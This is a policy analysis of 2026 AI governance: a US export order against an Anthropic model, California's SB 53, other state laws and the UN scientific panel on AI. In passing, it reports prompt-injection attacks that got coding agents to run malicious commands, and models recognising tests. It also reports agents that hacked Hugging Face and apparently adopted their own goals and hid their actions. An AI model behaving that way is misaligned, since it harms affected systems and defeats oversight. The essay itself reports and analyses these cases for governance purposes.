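The most useful result may be a scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack takes with it, and how easily someone could find the technique. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first two. A scale like this would have given both sides specific criteria to argue about in June. But companies that sell models have an interest in low scores, so CAISI or another outside body should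 do the scoring.

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The exact terms of the commitments are secret, so Anthropic's customers can't judge how likely another shutdown is.

### A voluntary system with an order behind it

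On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of trusted partners and had told officials who they were. It limited the launch at the government's request, so the Commerce Department didn't need a letter or a legal theory this time. OpenAI called the limited launch a "short-term step" and had already complained that the government's reviews were not sustainable.

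The system is officially voluntary. An executive order of 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, directed agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence. But a congressman asked Kessler how he could make the next company cooperate, and Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. A developer can still refuse, but after June doing so would be a large risk to its business.

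The White House said it finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. In September a coalition of left- and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that large companies had read the framework while developers of open-source models had mostly been left out. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

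Keeping the tests secret makes some sense, because a developer that had seen them could train a model to pass. Secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify, because a start-up needs to know whether its model is covered, how long a review takes and what happens if the government finds a problem, and none of that information would help an attacker.

Neither Congress nor the Commerce Department appears to have turned the June order into a public rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule published in November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to foreign data centres that will supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public has 60 days to comment. It controls remote use largely by controlling chip shipments, which wouldn't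 work for Fable 5 because Anthropic doesn't ship the model to its users.

### Speed and reach

The government has a good case on speed. A published rule takes months, and if Fable 5's filters had failed, attackers could have done a lot of damage in a weekend. The Commerce Department stopped worldwide access within hours, three days after the launch. No lawsuit over a chatbot has worked nearly as fast, and a use restriction like the DeepSeek order covers only government systems. The department also lifted its controls fairly quickly once it was satisfied. Kessler is right that an emergency letter can't wait for the State, Defense and Energy departments to sign off, as they do on ordinary licence applications.

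The order's reach was partly accidental, however. Export law concerns foreigners, so the order did not forbid Anthropic from serving an American criminal in the US, who lost access only because the company couldn't check users' nationality. If Anthropic had kept a copy of every user's passport, it could have complied by cutting off its foreign safety researchers while still serving the criminal. The risk came from what the model could do for any attacker, so a law based on nationality is a poor way to control it.

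The shutdown also deprived defenders of Mythos 5, which they use to find flaws before attackers do, and Axios reported that this weakened the cyber defences of allied countries. The 18-day gap may have done little harm, but nobody has published an estimate of it, which any fair assessment of the order would need.

### Was it favouritism?

Anthropic had reason to suspect that the order was politically motivated. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Other models with similar abilities reportedly faced no such order. In Anthropic's separate lawsuit over the supply-chain label, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from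 the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes the government's record justifying its actions as "slim", although a federal appeals court has sided with the Defense Department.

There is also evidence against favouritism. The warning came from Amazon, which loses money if Anthropic does badly. OpenAI also had to hold back its model. If Sacks's account is accurate, the two companies were treated differently because one agreed to a request and the other refused.

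The public evidence doesn't show that politics caused the order, but the department made that suspicion hard to dismiss by acting through a private letter, without a published standard or a comparison with other models. The approved list for Mythos 5 raises a similar problem because Lutnick could change it "at any time". That gave approved banks a reason to stay on good terms with him. Competitors left off the list had to manage without the model.

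Secrecy can also make a company too willing to accept the government's conditions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that investors would worry that the government could turn off the company's models whenever it liked. A company in that position might accept conditions that a court would reject, and the public wouldn't find out.

### A law for blocking a model

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The company repeated the point on the day it shut the models down and asked for a process set out in statute. The remaining disagreement is over what officials should have to show and to whom.

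A statute could keep the speed of the June order and change most of the rest.

| Issue | The June order | What a statute could require |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Immediate | Immediate |
| Whom it covers | Foreign nationals | All users, or those who pose the risk |
| Standard | None published | A public test, such as whether the model helps attackers more than available models do |
| Evidence | Verbal only, according to Anthropic | Written reasons within three days, classified if necessary |
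| Other developers | No published comparison | The same test for every comparable model |
| End | "Until further notice" | 14 days, unless a court extends it |

The provision in the last row shifts the burden of proof from Anthropic to the department. Under the June order, Anthropic had to satisfy the department without knowing what would be enough. Under the statute, the department would have to persuade a judge, and the model would become available again if the department failed. The risk is that a wrongly released model could do irreversible damage. The judge should therefore require only a reasonable likelihood of serious harm, not proof of it, and should be able to hear secret evidence.

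Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He has a point about detailed rules, since a test written around today's jailbreaks could be useless in a year. Congress could address this by putting the procedure in the statute and letting CAISI update the test. Mayer Brown suggests a more modest step that needs no new law. BIS could publish the technical features that concern it in an existing temporary category of the export control list, so that every developer would know the threshold. That would help with favouritism but leave open whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

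With a 14-day limit, the June order would have expired on 26 June. To keep Fable 5 unavailable any longer, the department would have had to explain to a judge what Fable 5 could do for an attacker that Haiku 4.5 could not. CAISI could probably have tested that in a few days.

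## California's expert report and the law that followed

On 29 September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the dangers of frontier models, and asked three academic leaders for advice. Their group reported in June 2025, and its advice helped to produce SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

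The law follows much of the group's advice on transparency but little of its advice on outside assessment. Legislators added independent audits to the bill a month after the report, then removed them in September after industry groups objected.

### The veto

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would have required developers to write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and submit to outside audits. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a state board to oversee them.

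Newsom thought the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only large and expensive models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). In the Office of the Governor's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence of how AI's abilities and risks are developing.

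### The group and its report

Newsom asked three experts to help the state "develop workable guardrails" for generative AI, according to *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a July 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener. They were Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.

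The group published a draft for public comment in March 2025. It received more than 60 comments, at least a quarter each from academics, companies and non-profit groups. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out on 17 June, less than nine months after the veto.

The California report relied mainly on existing research, including the first *International AI Safety Report*, and on history. Tobacco companies had suppressed research on the harm their products did, and oil companies had not fully shared what they knew about climate change. The report concluded that the people who know most about a product's risks may not tell anyone else. It also found that AI companies disclosed little. On an index of 14 major developers, the average score for openness was 31% on how they reduced risks and 15% on their models' effects on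 society.

The experts responded to the evidence dilemma by recommending rules that would produce evidence, an approach they called "trust but verify". Companies would choose their own safety methods, because they understand the technology best, but would have to disclose enough for others to check their claims.

The final report was firmer about the risks than the draft. It added new evidence from AI companies, including Anthropic's decision in May to put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because the company could not rule out that the model needed them. It also strengthened the draft's criticism of rules based only on computing power. It put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition of a reportable incident, so that important reports don't get lost among trivial ones.

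### What survived into law

The table compares the report with the bill as an Assembly committee amended it in July 2025 and with the law Newsom signed.

| Subject | The report | The bill in July | The signed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Disclose risks, safeguards, security and test results | Publish plans "in specific detail" | Publish the company's general approach and summaries of its risk assessments |
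| Incidents | Developers must report and users may | Report within 15 days, including loss of control that damages property | Same deadline, but most incidents count only if they cause injury or catastrophic harm |
| Whistleblowers | Consider covering contractors, and dangers that break no law | Employees and contractors | Employees whose job involves managing the risk of serious incidents |
| Outside assessment | Independent testing, with legal protection for researchers | Yearly audits from 2030 | No audits, but companies describe how they use outside assessors |
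| Thresholds | Avoid relying on computing power alone, and make updates easy | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in revenue, which the Attorney General could update | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue for the main duties, which only the legislature can update |

Under the text on GovBuddy's *SB 53* page, a large developer must write its own safety framework and follow it. The company does not have to prove that its model is safe; the state has to show that the company broke its own rules or misled the public. This gives companies a reason to be vague. If a developer promises to run four named tests and skips one, the violation is obvious, but a promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break.

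The whistleblower rules are narrower than the July version, but an older California law should protect some of the employees they leave out. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments limited who qualifies. An engineer who maintains servers may fall outside the new protection even if she discovers that her company skipped a safety test. The older law protects employees who report a violation of any law. SB 53 makes a large developer's framework binding, so skipping a test that the framework requires is now a violation, and the older law should protect the engineer if she reports it to the state. She would still lack protection if she reported a danger that broke no rule, and SB 53 would not protect a contractor.

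The law is weaker on outside assessment. A developer can apparently comply by saying that it uses no outside assessors. The law also gives independent researchers no "safe harbour", which the report had recommended because companies' terms of service often forbid safety testing and let the companies ban anyone who does it.

SB 53's thresholds go against some of the report's advice. The report warned against using general measures of company size, because a small company like DeepSeek can build a very influential model. SB 53 reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If a company with $400 million trained the most capable model in the world, it would have to report serious incidents, but its public report on the model would need only basic facts such as the release date and languages. Newsom signed SB 53 even though he had criticised a similar gap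 in SB 1047, which covered only large models.

### How much the report caused

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* page, ten weeks before the draft report came out. At first the bill included protections for whistleblowers and plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The state Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May.

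Wiener added the transparency and incident reporting rules on 8 July, three weeks after the final report. Eight days later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added the audits and attributed them to the group's recommendations.

Most of these ideas were older than the report. SB 1047 already included safety protocols, audits and incident reports, and leading developers had promised to publish safety frameworks at a summit in Seoul in 2024. But some details in the July bill seem to come from the report. The bill required the Attorney General to consider whether a developer could know early that a threshold covered it, whether the threshold was simple to apply, and whether outsiders could verify the result. The report lists the same three considerations. The bill also required companies to disclose how much time outside testers had with a model, whether they were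 independent, and what restrictions they worked under, all of which the report had recommended. The signed law requires disclosure only of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

Legislators gave the report a lot of credit. They wrote into the law that the group had "recommended sound principles", and the bill's sponsors matched the bill to the report point by point in a letter reprinted by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025). This credit probably overstates the report's influence, since quoting the governor's own experts was an obvious way to make a second veto awkward. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report "perhaps gave the green light" to Wiener's amendments. That seems about right, because the report made it politically possible to bring back part of SB 1047 in a milder form.

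Industry opposition did much to weaken the bill. The committee's September analysis (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) lists more than a dozen changes made "to address opposition concerns", including removing the audits and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also attributed the weakening to lobbying. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group, had argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and that publishing too much detail could help attackers.

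One late change went against the companies by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Another exempted information that is already public, which fits the report's advice to focus on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. Despite the concessions, the bill was more contentious than it had been in May, and the Senate approved the final version by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* page.

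### Criticisms of the group

All 23 authors came from the three leaders' institutions, and the group had no seats for unions, consumer groups or AI companies. By contrast, legislators gave unions three of the 14 seats on the body planning CalCompute, and reserved another three for ethicists, consumer advocates and similar groups. In the group's defence, anyone could comment on its draft, and academics had less to gain from a particular rule than a company would. But the authors summarised the comments without naming who sent them, so readers can't tell who asked for which change.

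Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, which supported SB 53. This doesn't show bias in the report, which he finished while at Carnegie, and some of its recommendations would have cost Anthropic money. Still, a future group could avoid some suspicion by publishing every comment it receives and asking its leaders to wait before joining a company their advice affects.

Others criticised the report's caution. The group declined to argue for or against any bill, and some commenters complained that the draft did not define terms such as "adverse event" and "harm". The group had good reason for this restraint, because opponents could have dismissed the report as campaigning if it had endorsed Wiener's bill, and exact wording might have gone out of date quickly. But legislators can also easily claim to have followed general principles. In September the Assembly committee still described SB 53 as an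 attempt to implement the report's recommendations, although the bill no longer required audits. If the group had recommended compulsory audits by a particular year, legislators would have found it harder to drop them quietly.

Some commenters thought the report was too harsh in comparing AI companies to tobacco and oil companies, because AI companies already publish safety documents and cooperate more than those companies did. The authors kept the comparison but wrote that they did not mean to suggest AI companies had the same motives. The low disclosure scores support keeping it, since even a well-meaning company can tell the public very little.

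### Why the advice became law

The timing helped a great deal because the group finished when SB 53 had passed only one chamber, so Wiener could still amend it. If the California report had taken as long as New York's study of biometrics in schools, which took more than two and a half years, it would have come out in 2027.

Newsom would also have found it hard to explain rejecting a bill based on the experts' advice, because he had chosen them himself and had written in his veto message that "safety protocols must be adopted". Australia, by contrast, never appointed the AI advisory body it had planned.

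Two other conditions had little to do with the group. Many of the new duties added little burden for the largest developers because they were already doing much of the work voluntarily. In the weeks before Wiener's July amendments, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI.

Despite this, legislators dropped the audit requirement. Commenters had told the group that there were too few qualified assessors and no agreed standards. That was a fair objection to starting audits immediately, but the July bill had already addressed it by delaying them until 2030.

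### The first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and it is still hard to tell how well it works. Large developers now have to publish safety frameworks, but legislators noted in the law that the major ones already did, so the documents are weak evidence of its effect. The bigger change is that a company can now be fined for ignoring its framework. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that must publish a framework, so bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

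The public can't yet find out how many incident reports California has received. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which handles disasters, and are exempt from the state's public records law. The office's first annual summary, which will omit company names, is due in January 2027.

ARI complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The paper also quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough". Before the bill passed, the state's Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year for its part of the work, and said it could not do that work without extra money.

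SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI's agents hacked outside systems in 2026, a gap that Wiener called a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's definitions help explain why. Under the signed law, loss of control over a model is generally reportable only if it kills or injures someone, or causes a catastrophe such as more than $1 billion in property damage. A model deceiving its own developer is a separate reportable category, but only if the deception clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. The July version also covered loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", which might have included a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

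The theft of a model is a more worrying example. Under the July bill, a developer would have had to report any unauthorised access to its model's weights. SB 53 as passed requires a report only if the access results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the company would not have to tell the state until somebody was hurt, when it could be too late to do much about it. The group shares some responsibility, because it recommended starting with a narrow definition. But its examples of harm included damage to property and financial interests, and it advised officials to review the definition often.

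Several basic questions were still open in November 2026, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Scott Singer, a lead writer of the 2025 report, was also the lead writer of a follow-up, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), which sets out these choices. It calls on California to develop better outside assessment, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

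### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a much tougher bill than SB 53. The RAISE Act, as it reached the governor, banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to FPF's *California's SB 53*. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 is closer to California's. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). But developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

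Illinois went further on independent audits, where California had retreated. Its law, SB 315, also takes effect in January 2027 and will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits. Californians may benefit too if the results become public, since developers generally offer the same models across the country.

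California's SB 53 probably had more influence on the final terms of both laws, especially New York's, than on the decision to legislate. Bommasani and colleagues noted in June 2025 that both states were already considering safety protocols and yearly audits, so Ziosi is only partly right to credit SB 53 with inspiring the laws.

Other states are considering similar rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, despite the federal government's opposition to state regulation. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that California legislators introduced bills in December 2026, including proposals for independent oversight of frontier developers. Members of Congress from both parties have drafted a bill that would override state laws on AI model development for three years. If it passes as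 written, it could suspend much of SB 53 before California has collected enough incident reports to learn from.

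## The UN scientific panel on AI

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI advises 193 governments, none of which has to respond. California's experts had a more direct route to legislation, because they advised one governor and a state senator already had a bill that could include their ideas. The UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, created the panel in August 2025. The panel's 40 members wrote a preliminary report in three months, published it on 1 July 2026 and presented it to governments in Geneva the following week. The report is a broad and mostly sound survey, but it is hard to point to anything a government has since done because of it.

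### How the members got their seats

According to Minkara, the idea for the panel came from an earlier UN advisory body on AI, which concluded that international talks needed a scientific basis. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, sets out the panel's mandate, which excludes military AI. Members review existing research and write a summary report every year, plus shorter "thematic briefs" when they see a need. Their work must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can describe what a policy would probably do but can't tell governments to adopt it.

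The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had to hold an open call with published criteria and propose 40 names, balanced by region and gender. The resolution allows at most two members with the same nationality or employer and excludes UN staff. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer. The final list covers 37 countries, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany.

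Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and must keep doing so if appointed. But the resolution doesn't specify which conflicts disqualify someone or whether the public may see the disclosures. This matters because four of the 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Such a member may know more about frontier models than most professors, but may also have to assess their employer's products. The resolution has no rule on whether members should stay out of the drafting in that case.

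The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list of members, which was approved 117–2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Another 72 countries did not vote, so support was wide but further from unanimous than it looks from the 117–2 result. Ukraine backed the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said helped to run a leading state-owned bank. The UK urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

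The UK's request was reasonable because the resolution doesn't say who sets the procedures. The Council on Foreign Relations explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles. Developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel, and richer countries refused.

Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) noted that people often call the panel an "IPCC for AI", after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The comparison is misleading about the role of governments. Governments help to choose the climate panel's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, which is one reason a full cycle takes six or seven years. A government that has approved a summary can't easily dismiss it later. The AI panel avoids that long negotiation, but governments can dismiss its conclusions more easily because they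 haven't approved them.

### A report in three months

The panel first met in March 2026. It met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online before it finished the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund gave money or other help. The members are unpaid, and AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* raises the concern that experts from poorer countries may struggle to find the time.

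The panel postponed wider consultation with outside experts, and parts of the report seem rushed. In the executive summary, the panel wrote that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the economics chapter, the figure is roughly 60%, covers only the United States and is measured from 1940. The error is small, but a minister who reads only the summary will not see the correct version.

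The panel describes the report as a "broad consensus" and doesn't expect every member to endorse every point. The panel doesn't record who disagreed or about what. When studies conflict, it usually presents their results side by side. On jobs, for example, it cites a relative fall of about 15% in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data showing almost no effect. It takes the difference as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be true, but the American figure covers only young workers, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

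The panel is more careful about what nobody knows yet, listing seven areas where it can't draw confident conclusions, including how far AI raises the risk of deliberately created pandemics and whether existing governance measures work. However, it doesn't grade its confidence in individual findings. The climate panel labels its findings on a scale from very low to very high confidence, so a minister can judge how far to rely on each one. The AI report can list a result from a single experiment alongside one that many studies support.

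### What the panel found

The panel's main conclusion is that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone can measure or govern them. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On a test of PhD-level science, the best models' scores rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. The panel also reported that a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. With help from advanced models, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

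The panel was much less impressed by the safeguards. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that companies choose to share. The panel therefore concluded that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". It shared the *International AI Safety Report*'s concern that models can recognise when they are being tested. In one study, attackers hid instructions in material that AI coding agents read, and got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. Once a developer has released a model's weights for anyone to download, it can do almost nothing to stop misuse.

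The panel also addressed human oversight, which US agencies rely on heavily. It found that adding a human reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, doesn't necessarily improve the results. It suggested using people where uncertainty is high, where context and ethics matter, or where no automatic check exists yet. The finding supports the doubts about AI tools that rank applicants for federal jobs.

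Some of the most useful material has little to do with frontier models. Translation software has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. A health ministry in East Africa could act on this now by testing a tool in local languages before buying it, whether or not AI ever surpasses human hackers.

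The panel also describes a trial with nearly 1,000 secondary school students in Türkiye. An ordinary chatbot improved their scores in maths practice by 48%, and a tutor that gave hints improved them by 127%. But when researchers tested the students later, those who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had no AI. The tutor that gave hints reduced this harm. The trial is better evidence than New York City's pilots are likely to produce, although it too concerns older students.

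### What it declined to recommend

The panel counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to companies' voluntary promises, and says that few include any measurement of their effects. It describes a mixture of binding and voluntary measures as a "balanced approach", but doesn't tell governments to license models, pause development or adopt any particular law.

In practice the panel doesn't always keep to description. It wrote that AI agents are a change that "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems. It also warned that banning all generative AI for minors would conflict with beneficial uses in education and health. It called a UN-based platform a "promising option" for continuing talks between developers, governments and scientists, which is slightly awkward because the panel is itself a UN body. Guterres went further at the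 launch and told governments "Do not wait", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). As a politician he is free to give this advice, but a reader could easily mistake it for the panel's.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build and train the systems. He is right about the definition, which describes machines that "perceive, learn and act". But "erases" in his title is too strong, because the panel says plainly elsewhere that private firms decide on training data, safeguards and release.

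Tech Policy Press's *The UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* argues more convincingly that the panel never explained how it chose and ranked its topics, so readers can't tell whether a topic is prominent because it matters most or because of who sits on the panel. The article also criticizes the panel for dwelling on the failings of governance rather than building on rules already in force, such as the EU's AI Act and China's binding rules on algorithms. The panel could fix both problems in its first comprehensive report, which the United Nations (2026) expects in 2027.

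### Two days in Geneva

The resolution that created the panel also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies and other groups. The panel must present its yearly report there. The first Dialogue, on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 countries, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026).

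The governments had the same report, but their priorities differed. EJIL: Talk! found that the statements of the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law. Those of Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, didn't mention human rights at all, although the panel had given the subject a whole chapter. Governments with the same evidence on how AI affects privacy may still value privacy differently.

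They agreed most on access to the technology. The panel reported that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI clusters and China 15%. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) also highlights this concentration and the resulting gap between the two countries and everyone else. According to EJIL: Talk!, access is the one theme on which the Dialogue could produce actual commitments.

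Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that participants asked for adaptable rules, more cooperation and a move from abstract ethics to implementation. Participants have not yet had to say which of the panel's findings they accept or what they will do about them.

One presentation also showed how hard it is to separate the panel from national politics. Song Haitao, a panel member who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, told the meeting that developing countries lack the capacity to test AI systems and audit their safety, which was one of the panel's findings. According to *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026), he added that China was helping to build that capacity through the UN. Members serve in a personal capacity, so it is unwise for them to praise their own governments while presenting the panel's work. But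 the account comes from China's state news agency, which had its own reasons to highlight the remark.

The next Dialogue takes place in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on technology. The Dialogue's first negotiated text is therefore unlikely to appear within ten months of the report, and it won't be binding.

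### The American objection

The United States objected to the UN's plans in September 2025, at a Security Council debate the day before the Dialogue's official launch, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts*. In February 2026 the US representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than "regulate or stifle" a technology that would decide economic and strategic competition. She also said her country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and criticised the selection of the panel's members as "nontransparent".

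Most of this is wrong as a description of the panel. The panel can't regulate anything, and the United States gives up no authority by receiving a report. The panel includes experts from China, Russia and Iran, but its report doesn't read like the work of authoritarian governments. It warns about mass surveillance and "authoritarian capture", and it cites a study of 37 countries which found that language models rate countries with tighter media control more favourably.

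The objection is stronger as a prediction. Guterres openly wants shared rules, and he presented the report as a reason to act. General Assembly resolutions mostly don't bind countries, but they can shape later treaties and national laws. In the Assembly, countries with no AI industry can easily outvote the country with the largest. An American official who opposes global AI rules therefore has some reason to resist the first step, even if that step is harmless.

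The complaint about selection also has some merit. The criteria were public, but Guterres did not have to explain why he chose these 40 people over the other 2,560 or so, and governments voted on the whole list at once. He could have addressed the complaint by publishing a short reason for each choice, though this probably wouldn't have changed the American vote.

American opposition hurts the panel more than one vote in 193 normally would, because most of the leading AI developers are American and the US government is best placed to make them share information. American scientists still take part, and American companies can cooperate voluntarily, but the panel can't count on the US government's help.

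### A yearly report on a field that changes monthly

The panel works quickly for a UN body, but slowly compared with the pace of AI progress. It cites a study finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, if models can do four-hour tasks when one report comes out, they will be able to do tasks of between 13 and 32 hours by the next. In July the panel reported a top score of 45% on Humanity's Last Exam, and four months later Anthropic announced a score of 74.2% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Anthropic's model used tools such as web search, which may explain part of the difference, but a government relying on the July figure would still have been badly out of date.

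The panel addresses this with thematic briefs. On 21 September it published the first, on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concluded that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity and, more worryingly, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. The panel avoided predicting a severe loss of control, but said that this uncertainty was not evidence of safety.

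The brief came out within months, and UN officials had no power to review or approve its findings. But briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out, and the panel released this one unedited. That seems acceptable for news about a serious incident, as long as the panel corrects any mistakes in its next full report.

Speed doesn't solve the panel's shortage of data, because the panel reviews existing research and can't demand companies' test results. Before the panel existed, Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that insisting on peer-reviewed research would rule out the newest information, which companies hold. The panel chose to use company sources, and its account of AI's hacking abilities relies heavily on what Anthropic published about its own model, Mythos. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, provided some outside confirmation. The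 panel would have had much less to report if Anthropic hadn't published that information.

### The International AI Safety Report

Carnegie also argued that no single body could be inclusive, fast, rigorous and well informed at once, and that several should complement each other. The *International AI Safety Report* is the other main global effort. Governments agreed to it at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. More than 30 countries and several international organisations, including the UN, nominate advisers, but the scientists who write it decide its content.

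The chair of the 2026 safety report, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The two reports overlap a good deal. The UN panel cites the safety report repeatedly and borrows its account of the evidence dilemma, so the two aren't independent sources where they agree.

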